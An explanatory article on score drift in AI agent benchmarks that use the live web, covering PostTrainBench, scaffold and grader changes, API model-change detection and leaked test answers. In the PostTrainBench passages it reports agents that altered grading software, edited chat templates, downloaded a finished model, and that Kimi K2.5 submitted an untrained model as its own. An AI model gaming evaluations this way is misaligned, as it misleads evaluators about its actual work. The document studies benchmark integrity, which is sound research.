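# Score drift in AI agent evaluations that use the live internet

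## What a score on a live-internet task measures

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running code and downloading files. Researchers evaluate agents by scoring them on tasks, many of which allow use of the live internet. Because the internet keeps changing, the same agent can score differently on the same tasks a year later, which is called score drift. This can mislead anyone who compares results from different dates to judge how fast AI is improving. A newer model may score higher because helpful pages have appeared since the older model was tested, or lower because pages have disappeared.

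*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives agents a task that depends on the web. Each agent receives a small language model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and a target test, such as school mathematics or Python programming. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a processor built for AI work, to train the model to score as high as it can on that test. It gets no starter code or training data, and its instructions include the line "Internet access is unrestricted." In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and started training on about 203,000 examples. This took too long, so it cut the set to 20,000 and later used 30,000. It also downloaded a configuration file that the trained model lacked. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the small model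 scored 37.3% on the Python test, up from zero.

If someone repeated this run a year later with the same agent, instructions, processor and time limit, the score could differ from 37.3% because the web had changed. The agent might find a better set of exercises or a guide to training this very model written since the first run. It might also find that a dataset had been withdrawn by its owner. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which appeared eight months after *PostTrainBench*, compared newer agents on the same small models and tests under the same ten-hour limit. Some of those agents ran on models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, that did not exist when the first results came out. Their scores therefore reflect a later web as well as later models.

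### Agents, tasks, graders and runs

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Training Gemma-3-4B to write Python in ten hours is one task. Each attempt at a task is a run (Anthropic's word is "trial"), and its transcript is the complete record of the run, including every search, command and reply. The grader turns the result into a score. It may be a person, another language model with a list of criteria, or a few lines of code that compare an answer with a stored key. A good grader usually checks the outcome rather than the agent's account of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check the airline's database for a reservation.

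An evaluation always scores a model together with its scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and a record of everything so far, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, carries out the request and adds the result to the record. It also selects what to drop when the record grows too long. The same model can perform very differently in two scaffolds. Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max in Codex CLI, a scaffold from the model's own maker, and it averaged 19.7% across their tasks. In OpenCode, a scaffold that works with models from many companies, it averaged 7.7%, barely above the 7.5% that the small models score with no training.

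### Expected score and score drift

Let Y(m, w) stand for the expected score of model m on the web of date w. "Expected" means the average over a very large number of runs, so that the luck of any one run drops out. Four things stay fixed throughout:

- the tasks
- the scaffold
- the budget of time and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes)
- the grader

The budget belongs on this list because agents do different work under different limits. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, the ranking of the models changed with the time limit. A time limit alone doesn't fully specify the budget, because an agent can take more steps in the same ten hours if the provider starts to serve the model faster. An evaluator should therefore log tokens too.

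Score drift between an earlier web date w₁ and a later one w₂ is then

Y(m, w₂) − Y(m, w₁).

Drift compares the same model's average score on the web at two different dates. If an agent averages 20 points on the web of March 2026 and would average 26 on the web of March 2027, its drift is +6 points. Another model may have a different drift over the same year, since a better dataset posted that year helps only an agent that finds it and knows how to use it.

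The letter w covers web pages, the software packages, datasets and models that the agent can download, the order of search results, and websites' rules for admitting or refusing automated visitors. It includes the search engine's index but not the program that sends queries to the engine, which is part of the scaffold. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a live-web score as a joint property of the model and the time of the test.

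Scores can drift up or down. New tools, datasets, papers and leaked answers raise them, while lost or altered pages lower them. Zhu and colleagues give a clear example of downward drift. They ran one agent, with identical prompts, tools and step limit, on the live web and on stored copies of the pages from when the test's makers wrote its questions. One question asked for the current headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines had attended. The agent found the right name in eight steps with the stored pages. On the live web, the school's site blocked every request, and the agent used all twenty steps without settling on an answer. Zhu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, and it does not show how common the problem is. The comparison also favors the stored pages, because a hand-picked set of relevant pages is easier to search than the whole web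 was on any date.

For some tasks, the drift may be close to zero. Five models attempted every task in *OWE-Bench* with and without search over a stored copy of web material, and search raised their average score by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018). The researchers checked five tasks to see whether agents used search, and found that 79 of 80 runs did. Those runs scored the same as runs without it. If all the stored material adds nothing to a score, a year of ordinary additions to it will probably add little, though a posted solution to one of the tasks could add more.

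### Four other causes of a changed score

An evaluator who runs an agent today and again in a year sees only the difference between the two scores. Drift may account for some of it. The rest can come from an unannounced change to the model, a change to the scaffold, grader or answer key, or chance. Each of these shows up in a different record.

Most evaluators reach a model through a provider's interface and cannot see what runs behind it. The provider can replace or alter the model without changing its name. In January 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for one of Mistral's models to a different, larger model. Together AI disclosed the switch in its public changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also detected it from the outside in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including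 this one. Their method looks for prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's response. Even a slight change to the model then makes it favor one of the words, so a few repeated requests a day are enough to detect the change.

An earlier method needs more access but is more sensitive. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for jumps in these values. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. The average was 0.86 changes per service per year of observation, so a year between two evaluations is ample time for a change to occur, although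 the rate varied widely and the 19 OpenAI services showed none. The method can detect a single step of further training, and many changes that small would not affect a task score. An evaluator who logs such probes at both dates can check whether a change in the model needs to be considered as a cause of score drift.

The scaffold can change while the model behind the interface does not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced many complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, the company's programming scaffold. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction on April 16 to keep messages short. That instruction lowered the score on one of the company's evaluations by 3%. Anthropic had reversed all three changes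 by April 20, with version 2.1.116. An evaluator who had recorded the scaffold's version number, full prompts and settings in March could have explained a drop in score, but one who had recorded only "Claude Opus 4.6" could not. It is safer to store these details every time than to wait for a suspicious score, because Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem.

Fixing bugs in a grader can change a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published papers. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". After the repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic changed the grader and the scaffold together, so the two scores don't show how much each change contributed. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out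 that the facts behind a live-web question may also change, making the stored answer wrong even though nobody has edited it.

Scores are harder to interpret when the grader also reads the live web. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks such as finding a backpacking bag under $75, and its grader opens the pages an agent cites to check whether they support its claims. If the shop raises the price after the agent has answered, a correct answer loses its support. Huang and colleagues stored one set of answers to all 77 tasks and graded it three times. The average score fell from 68.98% on the first grading to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Because the answers stayed the same, none of this fall is score drift as defined above, which requires a fixed grader. They also ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, graded each run promptly, and saw no systematic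 decline. They consider this sensitivity useful, since a recommendation with an outdated price is less helpful to the person who asked for it. But it makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Evaluators can check for this problem by keeping the agents' outputs and grading them again. If the score changes, either the grader or the pages it reads have changed.

Scores can differ by chance even when nothing about the agent, the task or the web has changed. A model picks its words partly at random, and one early choice can send a ten-hour run down a different path. If an agent passes a task half the time, its result will often change between two runs. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% over three rounds of the training tasks in *PostTrainBench*, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between rounds, so a single round a year later could differ by several points even if the web stayed the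 same. Measuring how large a difference chance can produce requires repeated runs at each date, with every score stored separately.

Drift also shows up in the material that the agent received from the web. Error logs miss most of it, because web content usually changes without causing an error. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) resent recorded requests that agents had made to online services. Of the 938 requests that completed, 67% returned something different from the first time, and only 0.4% failed because a service had changed its format or lost its data. The results varied widely by subject. Services for software developers gave identical replies 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. An evaluator who keeps the full text of every search result and page can compare what the agent read on the two dates. A difference in the text does not prove that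 it changed the score, but if the agent's actions in the two runs diverge just after a page that differs, the change in the page is the first explanation to check.

### Three responses to drift

Testing every agent within a few weeks removes most of the effect of score drift from a ranking. *xbench* (2025), a set of recruitment and marketing tasks, ran its tests mainly in May 2025 for a similar reason, and warned that later changes to the products or the internet might alter the results. Such a ranking does not show how much agents improve from one year to the next. Evaluators have three options for measuring that improvement.

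Evaluators can measure drift by rerunning an unchanged older model at the later date and seeing how far its score has moved. This requires the old model and its original scaffold to still be available, and the *xbench* team observed that companies often take earlier versions of agent products offline. Evaluators can also correct for drift with statistical methods from educational testing, where examiners have long had to put results from different years' exams on one scale. Or they can freeze the web by giving every agent the same stored copy of it, known as a snapshot. Zhu and colleagues favour snapshots for comparing models, while accepting that a frozen web is less like the one in which people use agents.

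## How newer tools, models and papers make a fixed task easier

An unchanged agent can do better on an unchanged task if the web now offers something useful, such as software that performs a step faster, a dataset or model to download, or a paper explaining the method the task calls for. None of these has to contain the task's answer, so an evaluator who checks only for leaked answers will miss their effect. All of them could affect results on PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models.

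### What PostTrainBench fixes and what it leaves open

Each PostTrainBench run pairs one of four small models with one of seven tests. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and the last figure in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The tests are:

- AIME 2025, competition mathematics
- GSM8K, school arithmetic
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
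- HumanEval, short Python functions
- BFCL, function calling, in which the model turns a request into a correctly formed command for a program
- the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard
- an easier version of HealthBench, made up of medical conversations

This gives 28 pairings, each with its own ten-hour run. Rank and colleagues average an agent's results on each test over the four small models, then take a weighted average over the seven tests. The weight of test i is

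wᵢ = [1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ)] / Σⱼ [1 / (Iⱼ − Bⱼ)],

where Bᵢ is the average score of the four models before training and Iᵢ is the average score of the versions that their own makers trained to follow instructions. The gap I − B is 27.5 points for AIME and 83.5 for function calling, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much. Another language model reads the code from each run to check that the agent did not train on the test's own questions or submit a different model. If it finds a violation, the run receives the untrained model's score.

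Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9% across seven tests. Claude Opus 4.6, added to the results in February 2026, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models average 7.5%, and their makers' own versions average 51.1%. The function calling score rose from 1.8% to 75.9% between the two Claude models, which accounts for 5.5 of the 13.3 points gained, even though that test has the smallest weight. The Python programming score rose by less than two points and added 0.2 to the average.

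Rank and colleagues present this rise as progress between generations of models. They did not measure drift, and their changelog from February to April 2026 lists no new run of Sonnet 4.5 on the later web. It is therefore unknown how much the web contributed to those 13.3 points. Its contribution may be small, since some of the public datasets that agents used were already old, such as MBPP, a set of Python exercises from 2021.

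*TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026, reprints the official results of several newer agents. The table sets them beside the earlier scores.

| Model | Scaffold | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
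| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 27.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |

The testing conditions also changed during this period. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions early on, after one agent altered the grading software and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. In March 2026 they repeated runs for five models whose agents had edited the chat template, the fixed format that marks where each message begins. In April they added separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. These agents used more of their ten hours, so their scores are not comparable with the ordinary entries.

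A published score can also change without a full rerun. GPT-5.4 averaged 20.2% in the original paper and 19.0% in the later reprint. Four of its seven test results are identical in both, so the difference must come from regrading or replacing some of the runs.

Every agent gets the same small models, tests, weights, processor, time limit and installed packages. An agent may add other packages while it experiments, but the finished model has to work with the original set. Everything else comes from the agent or the web, including the training code, the data and the choice of method. Rank and colleagues plan to use newer small models and harder tests in later versions. That would change the task itself, so a difference in scores between versions would no longer be drift.

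Web access probably matters more at higher scores, where new tools, data and papers have more to contribute. Rank and colleagues expect raising the score from 7.5% to about 30% to be fairly easy, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raises their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues suggest that scoring much above 30% will likely take harder techniques, such as training the small model on a stronger model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol has already reached that range.

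### Better software

Installing newer software can let an agent get more done within the same limits. In the run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5's first attempt at training timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes with 38% of the work done. Training software about 2.6 times as fast would have finished in that time, and the agent could have kept its full set of exercises.

Faster software has much the same effect as a longer time limit, which helps some agents more than others. When Rank and colleagues varied the limit, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours. Faster software would therefore probably help GPT-5.1 Codex Max more.

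Software can also prevent mistakes. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools and instructions for agents that train models. The tools check the training data for errors before a run starts and train the model with an existing package, LlamaFactory. They then grade the result with the test's real grading program and keep a log of each attempt. With these tools and no change of model, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI rose from 23.2% to 26.9% on PostTrainBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

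GPT-5.4 scored 23.2% without the tools, which is higher than either official figure. But Yu and colleagues used a different processor, the H20, so this gap doesn't measure drift. The tools added 3.7 points, a modest gain given that Rank and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs of GPT-5.4.

An agent can score lower with part of a toolkit than with none of it. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6% with all of the tools and 26.7% with none. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training tools, the score fell to 20.2%. An agent that finds a new package on the web and uses only half of it correctly may therefore score lower than it would have without the package.

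Yu and colleagues supplied the tools themselves, so the tools were part of the scaffold and the experiment does not measure drift. But they also published the code. If an agent found and used it during a run, any resulting gain would be drift, because earlier agents could not have found it. The results suggest how large that gain could be, but they do not show whether an agent would look for the tools, or recognize their value, without being told.

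Agents also use software that they never install, such as tool servers, which are programs on other machines that carry out requests like searching a database. A server's owner can improve it at any time without changing the agent's own files. *DynamicMCPBench* repeated requests to tool servers and showed that the replies often change, but it did not show whether the newer replies are more helpful.

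### Better models and datasets

A new dataset can help an agent that finds it, judges it suitable and converts it to the right format. An older agent may not find it. When Claude Opus 4.5 looked for Python exercises, it searched for "magicoder OSS instruct dataset", so it already knew the dataset by name. An agent that searches only for names it learned in training will miss a better dataset published afterward. New datasets may therefore mostly help newer models, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the web from that of the model.

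Downloadable models can help agents even though agents are not allowed to submit them. PostTrainBench's rules allow an agent to download and run other models, but not to train them further, inspect their internals or submit them as its own work. Kimi K2.5 broke the last of these rules by submitting the finished Qwen3-1.7B after its training attempts failed. The rules do not expressly forbid using a downloaded model to write training examples. Those examples should improve as open models improve, although the model that writes them has to fit on the same H100 and share the ten hours with the training.

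In *ANDES*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much generated examples can help a weak agent. They argue that finding, filtering and balancing data from the open web overloads an agent's limited working memory. With their tool, the agent describes an ability, such as multi-step arithmetic, and states how many examples it wants. The tool draws situations from a tree of more than 1,000 and has language models write a question and an answer for each. It discards or rewrites weak examples, then returns the resulting set with a report on how repetitive it is, which the agent uses to adjust its next request.

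GLM-4.7 averaged 7.5% on PostTrainBench without the tool, no better than the untrained models, and 33.4% with it. The score for function calling rose from 1.5% to 85.7% and the score for school arithmetic from 18.8% to 72.0%, but competition mathematics rose only from 1.7% to 3.9%. The overall gain of 25.9 points is almost twice the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The difference in scores can't be credited to the data alone, because the tool also comes with instructions that guide the agent's whole approach. The lower score may also not come from a matched run, since it matches the public leaderboard's figure for GLM-4.7 in OpenCode. Still, the result shows that a weak model's score can depend heavily on the resources available to it.

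Suitable data may not accumulate online on its own. Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the first stage of training a language model could draw on Wikipedia, open-source code and other text that people had written for their own purposes. He argues that training a model to follow instructions takes tasks instead of documents, and that the public has built no comparable stock of tasks. If he is right, this kind of drift will be slower than the growth of the web suggests.

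His argument applies less to PostTrainBench than to training a large general-purpose model, because a PostTrainBench agent needs examples for only one narrow test. Agents have already found public datasets for programming and function calling, and a single good new dataset could change the result for one of the other tests.

### Published methods

A paper can change a score by giving the agent a method to try. PostTrainBench agents mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the small model learns to imitate example answers. Another method, GRPO, has the model attempt a problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. GRPO appeared in a 2024 paper, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper later described a procedure that applies it after a first round of imitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed this sequence in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Rank and colleagues saw no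 agent from another company use it, though all of them had access to the same web, so publishing a method evidently doesn't ensure that every agent will adopt it. The Claude agents may also have learned of the sequence in training rather than from a search.

*TrainExplorer* gives the best available evidence of what papers can add. Its developers collected more than 300 papers on training data and methods, chosen partly by citation count, and summarized each in an index. At the start of a run, an agent reads the index, opens the papers that seem relevant and lists methods to try. Other agents then test these methods, changing one part of the training process at a time. When both systems used GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for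 Claude Code.

The developers then removed the planning stage and repeated the tests on Qwen3-1.7B. The average score fell from 37.8% to 32.5%. The function-calling score fell by only one point and the medical score by seven. Competition mathematics fell from 6.7% to 1.1%, but AIME has 30 questions, so the difference is fewer than two correct answers. Removing the planning stage took away both the papers and the time set aside for comparing methods, and either loss may explain the fall. The experiment also compares having a library with having none, whereas a year of drift would add new papers to an existing library, which might matter less. The developers acknowledge that their system will get little guidance in fields with few relevant papers, where each new paper could matter more.

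An agent that knows a method often still has to work out how to implement it. The NanoGPT speedrun benchmark asks agents to reproduce improvements that people made to the training speed of a small language model. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints. The rest depended on implementing the method. Published code makes this easier than a description does, so the release of working code deserves a separate entry in an evaluator's log.

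A popular benchmark also attracts research on how to do well at it. *AutoTrainess* and *ANDES* appeared in June 2026 and *TrainExplorer* in November, and all three use PostTrainBench as their main test. *AutoTrainess* and *ANDES* also came with public project pages. An agent that searches for advice on this task can now find work specifically about it that was not available when Sonnet 4.5 ran. Using this material is legitimate, and a check for copied test questions would not flag it.

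### The same models with search limited to different dates

The studies above gave agents new tools or papers directly. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring drift. They kept the model and the task the same and changed the date of the material that a search could return. They collected abstracts of papers behind well-known scientific breakthroughs from 2000 to 2024, up to about 20 a year, and hid half or three-quarters of the words. An agent searched Google and filled in the gaps. Each search returned only material dated up to one of three cutoffs: three years before the paper's publication, its publication date, or three years after it. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o.

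The main score measures how close the completed abstract is in meaning to the original, and 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the two publication years that Xian and colleagues report in detail.

| Model | Words hidden | Published | Search to 3 years before | Search to publication | Search to 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 2003 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
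| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 2015 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 50% | 2003 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 50% | 2015 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 2003 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 2015 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75% | 2003 | 0.636 | 0.590 | 0.602 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75% | 2015 | 0.525 | 0.626 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 75% | 2003 | 0.729 | 0.706 | 0.826 |
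| GPT-4-turbo | 75% | 2015 | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2003 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2015 | 0.796 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

Moving the search date limit from three years before publication to three years after raised the score in six of the twelve rows, lowered it in five and left one unchanged. The changes range from −0.087 to +0.115 and average +0.017. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o mattered much more than the six additional years of web material, adding between 0.13 and 0.25 when the search ran up to the publication date.

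The small effect is surprising, because a search limited to three years after publication could return the abstract itself. The effect may have been small because the agents saw only short extracts from the search results, and because the models had probably read many of these famous papers in training. Each year also has few papers, and the results come without margins of error, so some of the variation between years may be chance.

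The search date mattered less for stronger models. Averaged over each model's four rows, the gap between the best and worst search date was 0.09 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.06 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.04 for GPT-4o. Xian and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The pattern may not hold for a task like PostTrainBench, because a model that can complete an old abstract from memory still cannot remember a dataset that appeared after its training, and a stronger agent may be better at using that dataset.

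In another test, agents chose among search tools that each covered a single year. Telling them to reason step by step about the choice raised GPT-4-turbo's score on half-hidden 2015 abstracts from 0.783 to 0.859, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.794 to 0.607.

### Which tasks are most exposed

Newer tools, models and papers can help with some kinds of task more than others. The following order, from least to most exposed, is based on how each kind of task works, because comparable measurements of drift do not exist for all of them.

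1. Closed puzzles, such as a logic problem stated in full. The question contains everything the agent needs, so the web helps little unless someone posts the answer.
2. Programming and engineering tasks that come with their own files and tests. Most of the work lies in the agent's own code, and in *OWE-Bench* a search over stored web material added almost nothing. A new package can still save some steps. A posted solution can save all of them, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now gives a score of zero to attempts that rely on one.
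3. Questions about facts on the web. A new page may bring together what an agent once had to gather from several. Other pages change or disappear, so drift can go in either direction.
4. Reproducing a published paper, as in PaperBench. The method is public from the start, and the large change comes when someone releases working code. Later releases have less to add.
5. Competitions with fixed data, as in MLE-bench, which uses 75 contests from the data-science site Kaggle. Many ask for a program that classifies images or text. An agent can download a model newer than the contest and adapt it, or read how earlier entrants won, while the standard for a medal stays where it was.
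6. Open-ended AI research, as in PostTrainBench and the NanoGPT speedrun. The aim is the best possible result, so almost any advance in software, data or methods can raise the score, and many researchers are publishing work on the same problems.

A task's exposure to drift also depends on how much room its score has to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 94.4% on PostTrainBench's function-calling test, above the 85.0% of the model makers' own versions, so a better dataset could add little. On competition mathematics it averages 7.5%, against 29.2% for those versions. The mathematics test has the largest weight of the seven, and each ten-point gain on it would add about 2.3 points to the overall score.

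## Leaked answers, changed pages and dead links

Some changes to the web, such as a better dataset or a faster package, help an agent do the work a task asks for. Others change its score without making it better or worse at that work. For example, an agent can look up a test's answers if someone posts them, and it may fail, however well it searches, if a page the task depends on goes offline.

### Answers that agents find during a test

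Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds a test's questions or answers online while it takes the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured it at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three tests:

- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert-written questions on a wide range of subjects
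- SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions
- GPQA, the graduate-level science questions that PostTrainBench also uses

The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of those pages was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to the official files, but other users had posted open copies.

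On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the agents, Sonar Deep Research, scored about 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies had raised the overall score by about half a point, because few questions were affected. Half a point is small, but Han and colleagues note that one point can change the ranking at the top of this test.

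The effect of leaks on an overall score is roughly

s × (a₁ − a₀),

where s is the share of questions whose answers the agent finds, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions with the answers in view, and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. Suppose an agent gets 95% of leaked questions right. If it would otherwise have scored 20% on them, each additional 1% of the test that leaks adds 0.75 points. If it would have scored 85%, the same leak adds only 0.1 points. Leaks therefore matter most on hard tests.

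Contamination causes score drift only when s changes between dates. If the same copies are online at two dates and the agent finds them both times, they raise both scores equally. Answers that a model memorized in training cannot cause drift, since an unchanged model has the same memory at both dates. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this internal leakage and distinguishes it from external leakage, which comes through search. Internal leakage can still distort a comparison between an old model and a new one.

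Han and colleagues came close to measuring drift by limiting agents' searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release and comparing the results with those from unrestricted search. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower with the limit, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, neither the limit nor turning search off made much difference. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and the agents ran in May and June, so a few months of new pages may have been enough to raise a score. Some of those pages may have helped legitimately, without containing answers. The filter also relies on dates in each page's metadata, which are sometimes missing, so it does not reproduce the earlier web exactly.

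Sites can also remove or restrict leaked answers, which could lower an unchanged agent's score. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, and warned that this might make their own results harder to reproduce.

### BrowseComp and the growth of leaks

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web at length. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found unintended solutions. The model's *System Card* (2026) records two corrections. In a setup where one agent directs several others, the check flagged 11 problems, or 0.9% of the test. Anthropic added to its list of blocked sites and reran those problems without the leaks. The agents still solved eight of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, the check flagged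 three problems that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The two corrections are the same size but come from different methods. If Anthropic had marked all 11 problems wrong in the first case, the score would have dropped to about 85.9%. Marking a leaked problem wrong assumes that the agent could not have solved it without the leaked answer, and the rerun shows that this is often false. The single-agent correction may therefore be too large.

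Both corrections changed how Anthropic graded the runs, so neither is drift as defined earlier. But they show that a score depends on how thoroughly the evaluator looked for leaks. An evaluator who compares scores from two dates needs to check both sets of transcripts for leaks in the same way.

More answers are likely to leak as people write about a test and publish the work of agents that took it. Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, found a research paper that reprinted a question and its answer from HotpotQA, an older test whose questions require facts from several documents. Papers often print such examples to show how a system works. Agents' own records can also leak answers. Pang and colleagues found cases in which an agent reached the solution traces of agents that had taken the test before it. Han and colleagues had warned that sharing search logs for research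 could spread test material beyond its original source. Evaluators who publish full transcripts let others check a result, but they may also leak the test.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more leakage overall in older tests. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions and used another language model to judge whether each retrieved page revealed the answer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

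| Test | Year of publication | Questions used | Questions with the answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2021 | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2025 | 149 | 2.0% |

Age explains only part of this pattern. MedQA is four years older than Medbullets but leaked at about the same rate. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums widely repost such questions. This comparison covers different tests at one date, so it does not show how fast any single test leaks.

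Once the agent found a leaked answer, it usually got the question right. On MedMCQA, it had the right answer in 19% of cases before a leak and in 79% one step later. This jump overstates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong whenever the agent had not yet proposed an answer. The agent's final accuracy is a better guide. It was about 95% on the leaked MedMCQA questions and 85% on the others. The leaks affected a quarter of the test but added only about 2.4 points to the overall score, if the leaked questions were otherwise of typical difficulty.

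Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination, 20.8%. However, the agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149 questions, which are worth two percentage points. Unless the detector missed several leaks, the rest of the gap probably exists because the 77 questions were harder. Pages that contained a question without its answer did not reliably help the agent.

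Some agents find a test's leaked answers far more often than others. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and answer in 60% of cases, Step Deep Research in 9% and Valyu Deep Research in none. Yet Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks could have added little to its score. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspected that those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If a search engine later starts to index such pages well, an unchanged agent could begin to find answers that had been online for years.

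### The limits of blocking

The usual defense is to block the sites that host leaked answers. Pang and colleagues' software rejects searches that name a test and removes known sources of leaks from the results. It also stops the agent from opening those sources or any address that contains the test's name. This prevents the most obvious leaks, but it only covers places the evaluator knows about.

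Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only slightly and left plenty of useful material elsewhere, some of which may also have contained leaked answers. They thought two other common measures, canary strings and restricted access, offered little protection. A canary string is a distinctive run of characters that a test's makers put in their files so that developers can recognize the test and keep it out of training data, but some people had removed it before reposting the files. Restricted access does not stop a person who has the files from sharing them.

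To measure how widely test material had spread, Dammu entered each question from five tests into a search tool that combines results from several engines, then checked the first three pages of results for text matching the question and answer. He found matches for 9.2% of questions in SQuAD (a reading test based on Wikipedia), 5.8% in HotpotQA, 4.6% in SimpleQA, 1.8% in FreshQA and 1.5% in WebQuestions. The SimpleQA figure is about four times the figure from Han and colleagues, who counted only Hugging Face pages that agents retrieved.

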